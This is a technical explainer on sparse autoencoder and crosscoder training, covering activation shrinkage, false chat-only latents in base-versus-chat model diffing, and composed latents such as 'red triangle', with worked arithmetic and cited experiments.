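A batch of two inputs with k = 2 shows how TopK and BatchTopK differ. The first input contains one feature and has pre-activations 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The second contains three features and has pre-activations 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. TopK keeps two latents for each input, so it includes the spurious 0.4 and drops the real 0.9, for a total squared error of 1.03. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9. This gives one latent to the first input and three to the second, and reduces the total squared error to 0.38.

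During BatchTopK training, whether a latent fires on one input depends on which other inputs are in the batch. That would be awkward in use, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which they calculate by averaging the smallest positive activation from each of several batches. The finished autoencoder is therefore a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one threshold, whereas ordinary JumpReLU training can set each latent's threshold separately.

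On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, a BatchTopK autoencoder activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

The comparison with JumpReLU was closer. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK gave lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the language model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B it again had lower error, but did less damage to predictions only at the smallest budget, k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues stress the practical advantage of choosing L0 directly, since JumpReLU normally takes several training runs to find the λ that produces the desired L0. *Jumping Ahead* offers a way to avoid this search, using a penalty that grows as L0 moves away from a chosen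 target.

### Testing whether shrinkage has gone

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders with γ, their measure of overall bias in the scale of reconstructions. In a one-layer language model, γ was about 1 for Gated autoencoders at every penalty strength they tried. For ordinary L1 autoencoders, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty increased. They found the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B.

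Rajamanoharan and colleagues also reported that, at many sites in the language models, a Gated autoencoder needed half as many active latents as an ordinary one to achieve the same loss recovered. Some of this advantage may come from false positives in ordinary autoencoders. A latent that fires very weakly contributes little to the reconstruction but counts fully towards L0, and they accept that pruning such activations after training could close part of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then pruning with a threshold or a TopK rule was sometimes more efficient than training with a stronger penalty to reach the same L0.

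Anthropic replicated the basic comparison in 2024. Gated and TopK autoencoders performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than L1 autoencoders, even though the team had put more work into optimizing the L1 ones.

Gao and colleagues tested whether individual activations are still too small, which neither better reconstruction at the same L0 nor a γ near 1 can show. They ran the encoder to find which latents fired on each input, then held that selection and the decoder fixed while adjusting the sizes of the active latents, kept non-negative, to minimize the squared error. If a penalty has shrunk the activations, the adjusted sizes should be larger on average.

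The activation sizes rose on average in the L1 autoencoders, while the adjustments in the TopK autoencoders were smaller and had no overall direction. This is good evidence that TopK removes the bias, but its activations were still not optimal, since the adjustment noticeably reduced the error for both designs. The adjustment closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK, so the rest must come from which latents fire or which directions they write. This is consistent with the limited gains from rescaling a trained L1 autoencoder.

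Bal repeated the test in July 2026 on a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. The autoencoders had 128 latents, with about four active per input.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Fall in squared error | Average change in activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The L1 autoencoder's activations grew by nearly a quarter, while the TopK autoencoder's average activation size did not change. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Bal, who cautions that its figures describe an easy case and should not be used as benchmarks for real language models. It supports the direction of the effect that Gao and colleagues found, but provides little evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere.

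The TopK activations had large individual errors despite having no average bias. Correcting them removed almost two thirds of the squared error, but the upward and downward corrections cancelled out. A single-step encoder could cause such errors if it cannot fully separate overlapping features, though Bal attributes them to imperfect training.

Before the adjustment, the L1 autoencoders had an average squared error of 0.0143 and the TopK autoencoders 0.0106. Applying the percentage improvements gives roughly 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. These estimates are approximate because the averages cover three training runs, while the improvements come from a separate test on 5,000 activation vectors. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. If the estimates are right, the L1 dictionaries allowed better reconstruction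 even though they recovered only 77% of the 22 features on average, while the TopK dictionaries recovered all of them.

Gao and colleagues also found evidence that TopK reduces false positives. They searched automatically for short token patterns that predict when a latent fires. At a similar L0, the patterns predicted a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more wrong predictions. Random weak activations would be hard to predict this way, although activations that follow a simple pattern are not necessarily correct.

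### Few latents are still cheaper

All four designs still use a penalty or a budget that favours explaining an input with few latents. Training therefore still favours one latent that covers two features which often occur together over two separate latents. It favours latents for combinations such as "red triangle" for the same reason. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that its own variant has this limit and does not target absorption or hedging.

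Allowing more active latents does not solve the problem. When Bal raised k from 4 to 13 in the toy network, the squared error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to 11%. With 13 active latents in an eight-dimensional space, many different sets of directions can reconstruct most vectors accurately, so a low error no longer distinguishes the true ones. The pressure to use few latents distorts the dictionary, but reconstruction error alone cannot identify the features.

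## False differences between a base model and its chat version

Companies usually build a chat assistant by training a base model to predict text and then training it further on conversations. Comparing the two models internally, which researchers call model diffing, could reveal what the further training changed, including unwanted changes such as a tendency to flatter users. The first crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder built for such comparisons, used an L1 penalty, which led researchers to count many concepts as new in the chat model when the base model already had them.

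### One set of latents, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder as a sparse autoencoder that can read from and write to several layers or models at once. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run the same text through both and record the two activation vectors at each token. The encoder reads both vectors and computes a single activation zᵢ for each latent. Each latent then has two decoder directions, bᵢ for the base model and cᵢ for the chat model. Leaving out the constant offsets, the reconstructions and the loss are

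base reconstruction = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zₙbₙ

chat reconstruction = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + zₙcₙ

loss = squared error in both models + λ · (sum over latents of zᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖))

The decoder directions can have any length. If only the chat model represents a concept, the latent's base direction does not help the reconstruction, and the penalty should shrink its length ‖bᵢ‖ to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the two lengths to sort latents into shared and model-specific ones. A later version of their measure is

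Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖cᵢ‖ − ‖bᵢ‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction has vanished.

Lindsey and colleagues found three distinct clusters among a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet: shared, base-specific and chat-specific. Each model had between four and five thousand specific latents. The researchers took these to be features that the model had learned or lost in fine-tuning, but acknowledged that most were not immediately interpretable. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, a post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents out of 16,384.

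If a concept is absent from the base model, its base direction should have length zero. The interpretation of the clusters assumes the converse, that a length of zero means the concept is absent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the L1 penalty can make this assumption false.

### Complete shrinkage

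The first way, complete shrinkage, is the same L1 effect that occurs in single autoencoders, but acting on two decoders. Suppose both models represent a feature in the same direction, with strength 2.0 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model. Suppose also that one latent represents the feature and that its activation is fixed at 1, so each decoder's length equals the strength it reconstructs. The L1 penalty then reduces each length by λ/2.

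| λ | Chat length | Base length | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which means that its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The feature in this example is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, so it should not qualify. But it just meets the threshold at λ = 1.0, and at λ = 1.6 its base direction is zero. In a single autoencoder, the same subtraction would make one activation too small, but in a crosscoder it makes a concept that is only weaker in the base model look absent from it.

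The penalty does this because it adds the two decoder lengths separately. If the chat direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the two directions were joined into one long vector, the same base direction would raise that vector's length by only about 0.005, so it would barely be penalized. Lindsey and colleagues recommended the sum for finding model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the single-vector version produces no exclusive latents. The sum therefore creates the model-specific clusters, but it can also put shared concepts in them.

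Minder and colleagues used a loss based on the length of each error vector rather than its squared length, so the cutoff depends on how much of the input remains unexplained. At their final penalty setting of 0.041, an isolated base contribution would vanish if it were smaller than about 8% of the base model's total error with that contribution left out.

### Latent decoupling

In the second artifact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept in both models but uses different latents for each. Suppose the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with activation 3 and two decoder directions of length 1 adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation 3 and one direction of length 1, add 3 + 3 = 6. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same with one shared latent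 as with two separate ones.

Splitting a shared concept into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" latent can reduce the number of latents an L1 crosscoder needs. A concept may appear in both models on some inputs, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each situation. The L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two, one that fires whenever the concept appears in the chat model and one that fires whenever it appears in the base model. The "chat-only" latent then fires on many inputs where the concept also appears in the base model.

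BatchTopK changes both incentives. It doesn't penalize decoder lengths, so training can keep a weak decoder direction for the base model if it improves the reconstruction. It also limits how many latents can be active, and a split pair uses two of those places wherever both models have the concept, while a shared latent uses one.

### Latent scaling

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues adapted the scale factors that Wright and Sharkey had used to repair shrunken activations. Their test, latent scaling, takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

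β(base) = the β that minimizes the sum over inputs of ‖β·zᵢcᵢ − base activation‖²

The same calculation gives β(chat), and β(base) is then divided by β(chat). In the example with λ = 1.6, the latent contributes 1.2 in the chat direction, so β(base) is 0.8/1.2 and β(chat) is 2.0/1.2. The ratio is 0.4, which is the feature's true relative strength even though the crosscoder's base direction has length zero.

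To separate the two artifacts, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses whatever remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, while the reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's output. In idealized cases the results would be:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept exists only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
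| Complete shrinkage, as in the example | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, equal strengths | 0 | 1 |
| Properly shared latent, equal strengths | 1 | 1 |

The test can miss a concept that the base model already had, because it measures the concept only along the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning had rotated the direction by 90 degrees, the ratio would be zero and the concept would be wrongly classified as new. Large rotations seem uncommon in the L1 crosscoder, where the base and chat directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, this was true of only 61%.

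### How many chat-only latents were false

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but 2,132 of them (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, meaning they were substantially present in the base model too. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134, of which one had a ratio above 0.6.

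They repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models from Meta, a Qwen model that Nvidia had trained further on reasoning, and a version of Gemma trained on medical text. They compared each of the last two with the model before its specialized training.

| Model after fine-tuning | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
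| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues list the BatchTopK error rate in the last two rows as 0%, but there were no latents to test. These rows support the criticism of L1 but provide no evidence that BatchTopK identifies new concepts correctly after narrow training.

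On Gemma, BatchTopK combined a low error rate with many more strongly chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder. It had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13. Only 134 latents met the decoder-length cutoff, so the cutoff missed at least 167 of the 301. Decoder lengths were still useful for ranking latents, as they correlated with the error ratio at 0.87 and with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73.

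The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In some pairs, the two latents fired together, as expected from decoupling. But in about 60% of the pairs, they fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently. A search for similar pairs in the BatchTopK crosscoder found none.

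Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently. Many of its chat-only latents had even higher error ratios, which suggests complete shrinkage. Decoupling was less clear, with 17.7% of the reconstruction ratios falling inside the central 95% of the range for shared latents. Some latents did appear to be specific to the chat model.

The artifacts may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most model-specific latents. In the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, the chat-only latents with the highest ratios were also the hardest for an automated method to describe. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead proposed limited capacity as the explanation. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to represent more, and fire more often, to be worth including. In synthetic data with 700 true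 features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. The two explanations are compatible, and in the L1 crosscoder the latents that fired most often tended to have the highest error ratios.

### Adding the latents to the base model

A low ratio shows that a latent fits the chat model's activations better than the base model's, but not that it affects behaviour. To test for an effect on behaviour, Minder and colleagues added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the ordinary chat model. A smaller divergence means the added latents account for more of the difference between the models.

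The test used 512 conversations and the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half by Δ reduced the divergence by 50% over nine tokens near the start of the response, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found latents that mattered, but ranking by decoder length did not separate them from the false ones.

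Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of responses and 59% over full responses, and the results were almost the same for both crosscoders. BatchTopK gave better labels but did not capture more of the behavioural difference. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct was at least as useful for reducing the divergence as the part they reconstructed.

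Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had clear meanings, such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, jokes, and questions about the model's own experiences. Strengthening the harmful-request latent made the chat model say it could not provide instructions for making cheese, although it then gave some. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on those tokens alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. The latents' causal effect may therefore come partly from where they fire, as well as from the concepts they represent.

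### Later comparisons

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate budget to try to remove this bias. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed both tests did not increase.

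Three of them, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), soon questioned whether crosscoders should be the default method. In their June post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, they report training an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. Its reconstructions closed 88% of the divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Subtracting the activations removes whatever the models have in common, so the autoencoder does not need latents to represent it.

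Several papers have adopted the BatchTopK fix. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, uses it to avoid shrinkage and decoupling. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines it with a proposal by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to reserve some latents for shared features and penalize those latents less. But L1 crosscoders are still in use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares one with an autoencoder trained on activation differences, so its results don't cover the BatchTopK version.

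Even a latent that passes latent scaling may not represent a concept that is new to the chat model. Minder and colleagues note that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now appears in different contexts. A more basic error is that a crosscoder can produce apparently specific latents even when the conditions do not differ systematically. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages, controls for this by training a second, "null" crosscoder. It treats the differences as resolved only if the real crosscoder produces at least twice as many specific latents as the null one.

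## Latents for combinations such as "red triangle"

The sparsity term can give a latent the wrong meaning as well as the wrong strength. If an image model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, an autoencoder can describe a red triangle with two latents or, more sparsely, with a single "red triangle" latent, called a *composed latent*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the "red triangle" example to Wattenberg and Viégas.

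### Till's argument

Demian Till described this problem in a February 2024 LessWrong post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* Suppose a network has three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often appear together, while feature 3 is rare. An autoencoder with three latents would ideally give one to each feature. It could instead use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together. When features 1 and 2 appear together, only one latent then fires instead of two, but feature 3 has no latent. Till argued that training will prefer this arrangement if feature 3 is rare enough and the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

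The arrangement only improves sparsity if the first two latents stay off when both features are present, so the encoder needs negative weights. A one-step encoder can do this. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features, each either 0 or 1, then x₁ − x₂ is positive only when feature 1 is present alone, x₂ − x₁ only when feature 2 is present alone, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 only when both are present.

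A weaker penalty would reduce the incentive, but Till doubted that any setting is weak enough to avoid combinations and still strong enough to give each latent a single meaning. More latents might not help either. If features 1 and 2 appear together in varying proportions, the autoencoder can use the extra latents for different mixtures of that pair, and feature 3 may still have no latent.

### What a combination saves

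If two perpendicular features each have strength 1, separate latents for them each fire at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 (before multiplying by λ). A composed latent has a decoder direction of length 1 that points halfway between the two features. It must fire at √2 to reproduce their sum, which has length √2, so the L1 penalty falls by 29%, to about 1.41. Replacing L1 with an L0 penalty, which counts active latents, does not remove the incentive to combine features, because the count falls from 2 to 1. For n perpendicular features of strength 1, the L1 penalty falls from n to √n, and the count falls from n to 1.

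By the same arithmetic, how rare feature 3 must be before a composed latent replaces its latent depends on the L1 penalty λ. This calculation compares only the two dictionaries in Till's example and assumes that all three features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. Allowing for shrinkage, a latent for feature 3 lowers the loss by (1 − λ/2)² each time the feature appears, and a composed latent lowers it by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4 each time the pair appears. At λ = 0.2 these reductions are 0.81 and 0.107, so the dictionary with the composed latent has the lower loss if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. At λ = 1 the pair only has to be about three quarters as common as feature 3.

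With an L0 penalty, the two amounts are 1 − λ and λ, so at λ = 0.2 the pair has to be more than four times as common as feature 3. For a TopK autoencoder, the incentive depends on whether k is smaller than the number of active features. With k = 1, separate latents can represent only one feature of the pair and leave a squared error of 1, so the composed latent lowers the average error if the pair is more common than feature 3. With k = 2 and no other features in the input, the composed latent doesn't reduce the error.

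Independent features seldom meet these conditions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents on four independent true features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The most common pairs in this data occur on 1.25% of inputs, so a latent for one of them would have displaced a feature four times as common. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the same setup produced absorption, the hierarchical form of this problem.

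### Varying strengths and growing numbers

A composed latent writes its features in a fixed proportion. If their strengths a and b vary independently, the best a single latent can do with a halfway direction is to fire at (a + b)/√2, which leaves a squared error of

(a − b)²/2

For strengths of 3 and 1, the error is 2. A JumpReLU autoencoder's loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, so using the composed latent alone lowers the loss only if this error is smaller than λ. At λ = 0.25, the two strengths would have to be within about 0.7 of each other.

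A composed latent can still lower the L1 penalty when the two features have different strengths. It can represent the part they have in common, while a single-feature latent adds the rest. For strengths of 3 and 1, this lowers the penalty from 4 to √2 + 2, or about 3.41, with no reconstruction error. L0 doesn't change, since two latents still fire. A one-step encoder can only approximate the split, because it depends on which strength is smaller.

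The number of combinations also limits the use of composed latents. Three shapes and five colours need 8 latents as separate factors, but 15 as combinations. Adding four sizes raises the numbers to 12 and 60. With 8 latents, the separate factors reconstruct all 15 coloured shapes, while composed latents exactly match only 8. Each composed latent also fires less often. If shapes and colours are equally common and independent, "red" is useful on a fifth of the inputs and "red triangle" on a fifteenth.

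Composed latents are therefore most likely when features often appear together at correlated strengths and the dictionary has spare latents. A dictionary with a million latents has room for many common combinations, but far from all possible ones.

When several features of each kind are present at once, separate factors can now have fewer active latents than composed ones but a higher L1 penalty. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, and each input contains exactly three from each group, all with strength 1. Separate factors need 18 latents, of which six fire. A dictionary of all cross-group pairs needs 81, and nine of them fire if each latent responds whenever both of its features are present. Three of these latents together reconstruct each feature, so each fires at only √2/3. Their activations total 4.24, compared with 6 for the separate factors.

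An ideal solver could reduce the count too, by pairing the six features and using only three composed latents. But there are six equally good ways to pair them, and a one-step encoder has no simple way to pick one, so in this case its limitations favour the separate factors.

### Four features in two dimensions

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested Till's argument about three weeks after he published it. The data had two pairs of true features, which we can call red or blue and triangle or circle. Each input contained one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally likely. A small network learned to compress these inputs into two dimensions and reconstruct them. It placed red opposite blue on one axis and triangle opposite circle on a perpendicular one. Anders and colleagues then trained L1 autoencoders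 on the two-dimensional activations.

In the first version, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. Of five autoencoders trained with the same settings, only one found any true features, and the one with the lowest loss had learned combinations. Other learning rates and penalty strengths did not fix this. In the second version, the autoencoders learned combinations even more cleanly, although the two strengths were independent, which should have made the autoencoders less likely to learn them. A few runs learned true features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with latents for combinations.

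Commenters objected that the experiment was flawed. One pointed out that the autoencoder receives only points in a plane, and that nothing in its training data indicates which axes the experimenters had in mind. Four latents arranged as a perpendicular cross can describe every point in the plane at any rotation, so the commenter counted the result as a success. Another replied that the problem was worse, because the principal directions of the data already ran along the diagonals, where "red triangle" and the other combinations lie, and the autoencoder had just found those directions.

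The L1 penalties support the second objection. Every rotation of the cross gives perfect reconstruction, so the rotations differ only in their penalty. When both strengths equal A, the penalty is 2A for the original axes and 1.41A for the diagonals. When the strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the original axes and 0.94 for the diagonals. The data have no principal axes in either version, since the variance is the same in every direction, but the diagonals have the lower penalty in both.

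The first objection is only partly right. In the version with independent strengths, the data contain some evidence of the original axes, because position along one gives no information about position along the other. This is not true of the diagonals, where a point far out on one must be close to zero on the other. A method that looked for independent coordinates could have found the true features, but the L1 penalty favors small total activation instead.

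Anders accepted the criticism of the first version. He wrote that the features in that data were not the ones he had intended, so the autoencoder wasn't really learning composed features. He had not thought to check the principal directions in the second version, and he concluded that this kind of data was not the best way to study the question. He also agreed that the autoencoders had found four directions covering everything in the data, so the experiment did not reproduce the problem Till worried about, in which some features get no latent. But he maintained that learning the wrong axes would matter in a language model, where nobody knows how to recover the parts from their combinations.

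In a third version, 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The training objective probably did not cause these failures. If the small network kept the same layout, the average L1 penalty would be about 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the objective would favour the true features. In the comments on the first version, Till had noted that many runs did not reach the best solution for their own objective. He suspected that two dimensions gave training too little room to escape poor solutions.

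The experiment is also unusual in having as many combinations as features (four of each), so an autoencoder needs no more latents to represent every combination than to represent every feature. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features from larger sets, where combinations soon outnumber features. A commenter recalled an earlier experiment by Lee Sharkey and others, with many more features and dimensions, in which autoencoders recovered the data's features perfectly under some settings.

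### Composed latents in language models

Bricken and colleagues found latents in a small language model for "the" in mathematical prose and for "the" in physics writing. These latents became more specific as the autoencoder grew. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that wider autoencoders came closer to the network's own features, which might be even more specific. Till thought it more likely that the network has a feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and that wider autoencoders use their extra latents for more combinations of these.

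If Till is right, the decoder directions of related latents should overlap because they share a part. For example, the directions for "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 when the underlying features are perpendicular. A commenter found that latents in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. This fits Till's explanation but does not establish it, since the network itself may place related features close together, as Prieto and colleagues found.

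*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied a task where the relevant concepts are known. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had shown that the model uses the two names and their order. The order has only two possible values, so two latents should be enough to represent it.

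In one part of the model, the autoencoders used ten or more latents for the order of the names. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences that had the same order but nothing else obviously in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Overfitting does not fully explain it, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points, or on different data, found more similar latents than chance would predict.

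They reproduced the effect with activations drawn from two round clouds of points. An autoencoder with 1,000 suitably scaled random directions had a lower loss than the best one with a single latent per cloud, at every penalty strength they tried. A plausible reason is that a latent can match the centre of a cloud and some of the random variation around it. In that case the latent combines a real concept with noise, and a researcher will not find a meaning for it. Makelov and colleagues caution that over-splitting does not necessarily mean the autoencoder has failed, because the order of the names may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activity.

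The same study shows that the reconstruction is little help in deciding which description is right. Makelov and colleagues used labelled sentences to build two dictionaries without an autoencoder. The first had separate directions for each name and for the order of the names, so it needed three directions to describe a sentence. The second had a direction for each combination of name and order, so it needed only two. With 100 possible names, the first dictionary would contain 202 directions and the second 400.

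The second, composed dictionary can reproduce the first exactly by adding half of the order direction to each of the two names. In practice, the two gave very similar reconstructions, and one explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the other across the relevant parts of the model. The composed dictionary is sparser, so training that rewards sparsity would favor it. However, it is less convenient for editing, because changing the order means replacing two directions instead of one.

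Overall, the trained autoencoders looked most like a third kind of dictionary, in which each latent covers a small set of names and the sets overlap. Some of their latents, however, stood for a single name, and some for a name in a particular position.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and found that it could approximate many latents as sparse mixtures of more basic "meta-latents". Work on latents that fire together has found some groups whose members seem to combine as separate factors would, so autoencoders do not find only latents for combinations. It is unclear how these groups relate to the language model's own encoding.

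### When the model itself uses the combination

A composed latent can be correct, just as a "window-and-door" latent is correct if the network has only the merged direction. A vision model might well treat a stop sign as a single concept, in which case splitting it into "red" and "octagon" would be a mistake.

Till proposed checking whether the direction for a combination is roughly the sum of the directions for its parts. He argued that if this holds for many combinations, they are probably products of the autoencoder. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, gives a reason to doubt this test. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in later computations. Even if a combination's direction is the sum of its parts' directions, later layers may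 respond only to the combination. In the comments, the post's authors agreed that this argument against studying activations is not conclusive.

The distinction also applies to concepts that are not combinations. The Apollo post notes that an autoencoder with 500 latents can approximate a curve in a ten-dimensional space by using each latent for a short stretch of it. The reconstruction would be accurate and very sparse, but the network may use the curve as a single quantity.

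Researchers need to look at what the model does with the activations to settle such cases. If later layers respond to "red" in the same way whatever the shape, and to "triangle" whatever the colour, the separate factors are the better description. If they do something for red triangles that they don't do for either part alone, the combination has a role of its own. The activations alone may not be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

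### Penalizing similar directions

As a remedy, Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalizes cosine similarity between decoder directions. "Red triangle" has a similarity of 0.71 with "red" and 0.5 with "red square", so the penalty would be large for a dictionary full of combinations. The simplest version compares every pair of latents, or about five billion pairs for a dictionary of 100,000.

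A commenter tried a penalty of this kind on a one-layer language model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and the average number of active latents rose from 17 to 18. The penalty therefore did little harm to reconstruction or sparsity, but in this quick test the commenter did not check whether latents for combinations had been replaced by latents for their parts.

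Anders and colleagues found that penalizing similarity between latents did not help in their two-dimensional experiment. The four combinations lie along the diagonals, so they are at right angles or opposite to one another, as the true features are. The penalty depends only on the angles between latents, so it is the same for both arrangements.

Penalizing the absolute value of the similarity made some autoencoders worse, because two latents collapsed onto the same direction. Suppose two latents coincide and the other two are perpendicular to them. One of the coinciding latents has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the others, which total 1. To reach the unused direction, it has to pass through a position where all three absolute similarities are 0.71, which total 2.12. Training stops when the latents have collapsed because every small step away raises the penalty.

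Later designs use different penalties. OrtSAE, as described in *MetaSAEs* (2026), penalizes high similarity between latents, but only within chunks of the dictionary, to reduce the number of comparisons. *MetaSAEs* itself trains a second autoencoder alongside the first and penalizes latents that the second can rebuild from a few parts. This penalty is closer to the definition of a composed latent, since two latents can be similar without either being a combination. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes each latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions, mainly to discourage several latents from representing the same concept.

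Researchers also commonly use similarity to measure composition. *C²R* (2026), which proposes another training method, follows Bussmann and colleagues in averaging each latent's highest similarity to any other latent. It reports that its method has the lowest composition of those it compares, including on a language model with 8 billion parameters. But a low score does not guarantee that the latents represent separate factors. The composed latents in the two-dimensional experiment would get the same score as the true features, and a dictionary that contained only "red triangle" and "blue circle" would also get a perfect score. And a correct dictionary would score badly if the network's own features overlap.

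### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the latent activations. Each active latent costs some bits for its strength and some to identify it among all the others, so a wider dictionary makes every active latent more expensive. Their upper bound for one input is

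bits = L0 × (B + log₂ n)

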